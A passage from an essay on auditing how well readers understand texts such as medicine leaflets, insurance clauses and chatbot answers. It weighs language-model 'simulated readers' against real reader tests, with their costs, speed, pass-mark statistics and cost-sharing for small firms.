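A simulated reader could answer questions about thousands of texts in an afternoon. The simplest use is to check whether an answer contains the necessary information, as Qiu and colleagues did. If a model with no other source can't work out the daily limit from the text, a patient probably can't either.

A language model's success with a text is much weaker evidence about human readers than its failure. The model has already learned a great deal about medicines, so it may give the right answer even when the text doesn't. It also processes the whole text, while many people seem to stop once they think they have an answer. According to *Read But Not Understood*, OpenAI's o3 found a coverage problem that the researchers had missed, so it would be a poor substitute for a homeowner who stops reading at the word "earthquake".

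Telling the model to behave like a hurried patient who left school at 16 might help, but it might also produce a stereotype. The auditor would have to check the simulation against real readers, using texts and results that could not have been in the model's training data. A good simulation should answer each question correctly about as often as real readers do, and choose the same wrong answers. It should also predict which of two versions of a text people will understand better, because a model could rank easy and hard subjects correctly and still fail at that.

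The hardest test for a simulated reader is a text that makes people do worse, as the earthquake clause did when homeowners had to judge a fire. If the simulated reader had done better after reading that clause, the audit would have approved the wording that misled them. The auditor would also have to repeat the validation whenever somebody changes the model behind the simulation or starts revising texts to raise its scores. Until a simulation passes tests like these, auditors can more safely use it to choose which texts real people should read first.

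### Cost, speed, certainty and small firms

A formula costs almost nothing, and the audit in the table costs at least $13,000. If a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month, the audit costs about 13 cents per answer for one month, and less if it covers several months. That would be a waste of money for a chatbot that recommends films, so a regulator could reasonably require reader tests only where people could lose their health, home or savings by misunderstanding an answer.

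Speed is a more serious difficulty. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and nobody can test an answer on readers before the user sees it. An online panel can supply several hundred readers within days, so the developer could run a test before a major release, while a small share of users try the new version. Between releases, surface checks can show when to test again. Users would still be exposed to mistakes that arise between tests, as they would be with a formula.

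Businesses also want to know in advance whether they comply, which has always been the best argument for numerical standards. Reader tests can't give them as much certainty as a formula, but larger tests come much closer than the leaflet test does. The table compares the EU's pass mark with an invented one that requires 185 correct answers out of 246, or about 75%.

| Share of all users who would understand | Chance of passing with 16 of 20 | Chance of passing with 185 of 246 |
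|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | 24% | 4% |
| 80% | 63% | 97% |
| 90% | 96% | Almost 100% |

A business whose text 80% of users understand would fail the smaller test more than a third of the time but would hardly ever fail the larger one. The regulator could also publish the procedure and the question-writing rules, require companies to register each test before running it, and accept a pass as proof of compliance for a fixed period. Registration would stop a company from repeating a test until it passed by chance and reporting only that result. Boardman's defence offers similar certainty, since an insurer that tests its wording early would have the evidence before any dispute.

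Even one large test would be expensive for small firms, but many of them use the same texts. A single test of the national homeowners' template would serve every insurer that uses it unchanged. European regulators already allow a drug company to rely on the test of a sufficiently similar leaflet. Similarly, a company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of clinics could pay for the main audit and share the results with them. A clinic that adds its own drug list or instructions would need its own check, because it has changed what the seller tested, but twenty interviews would probably be enough to find the worst faults.
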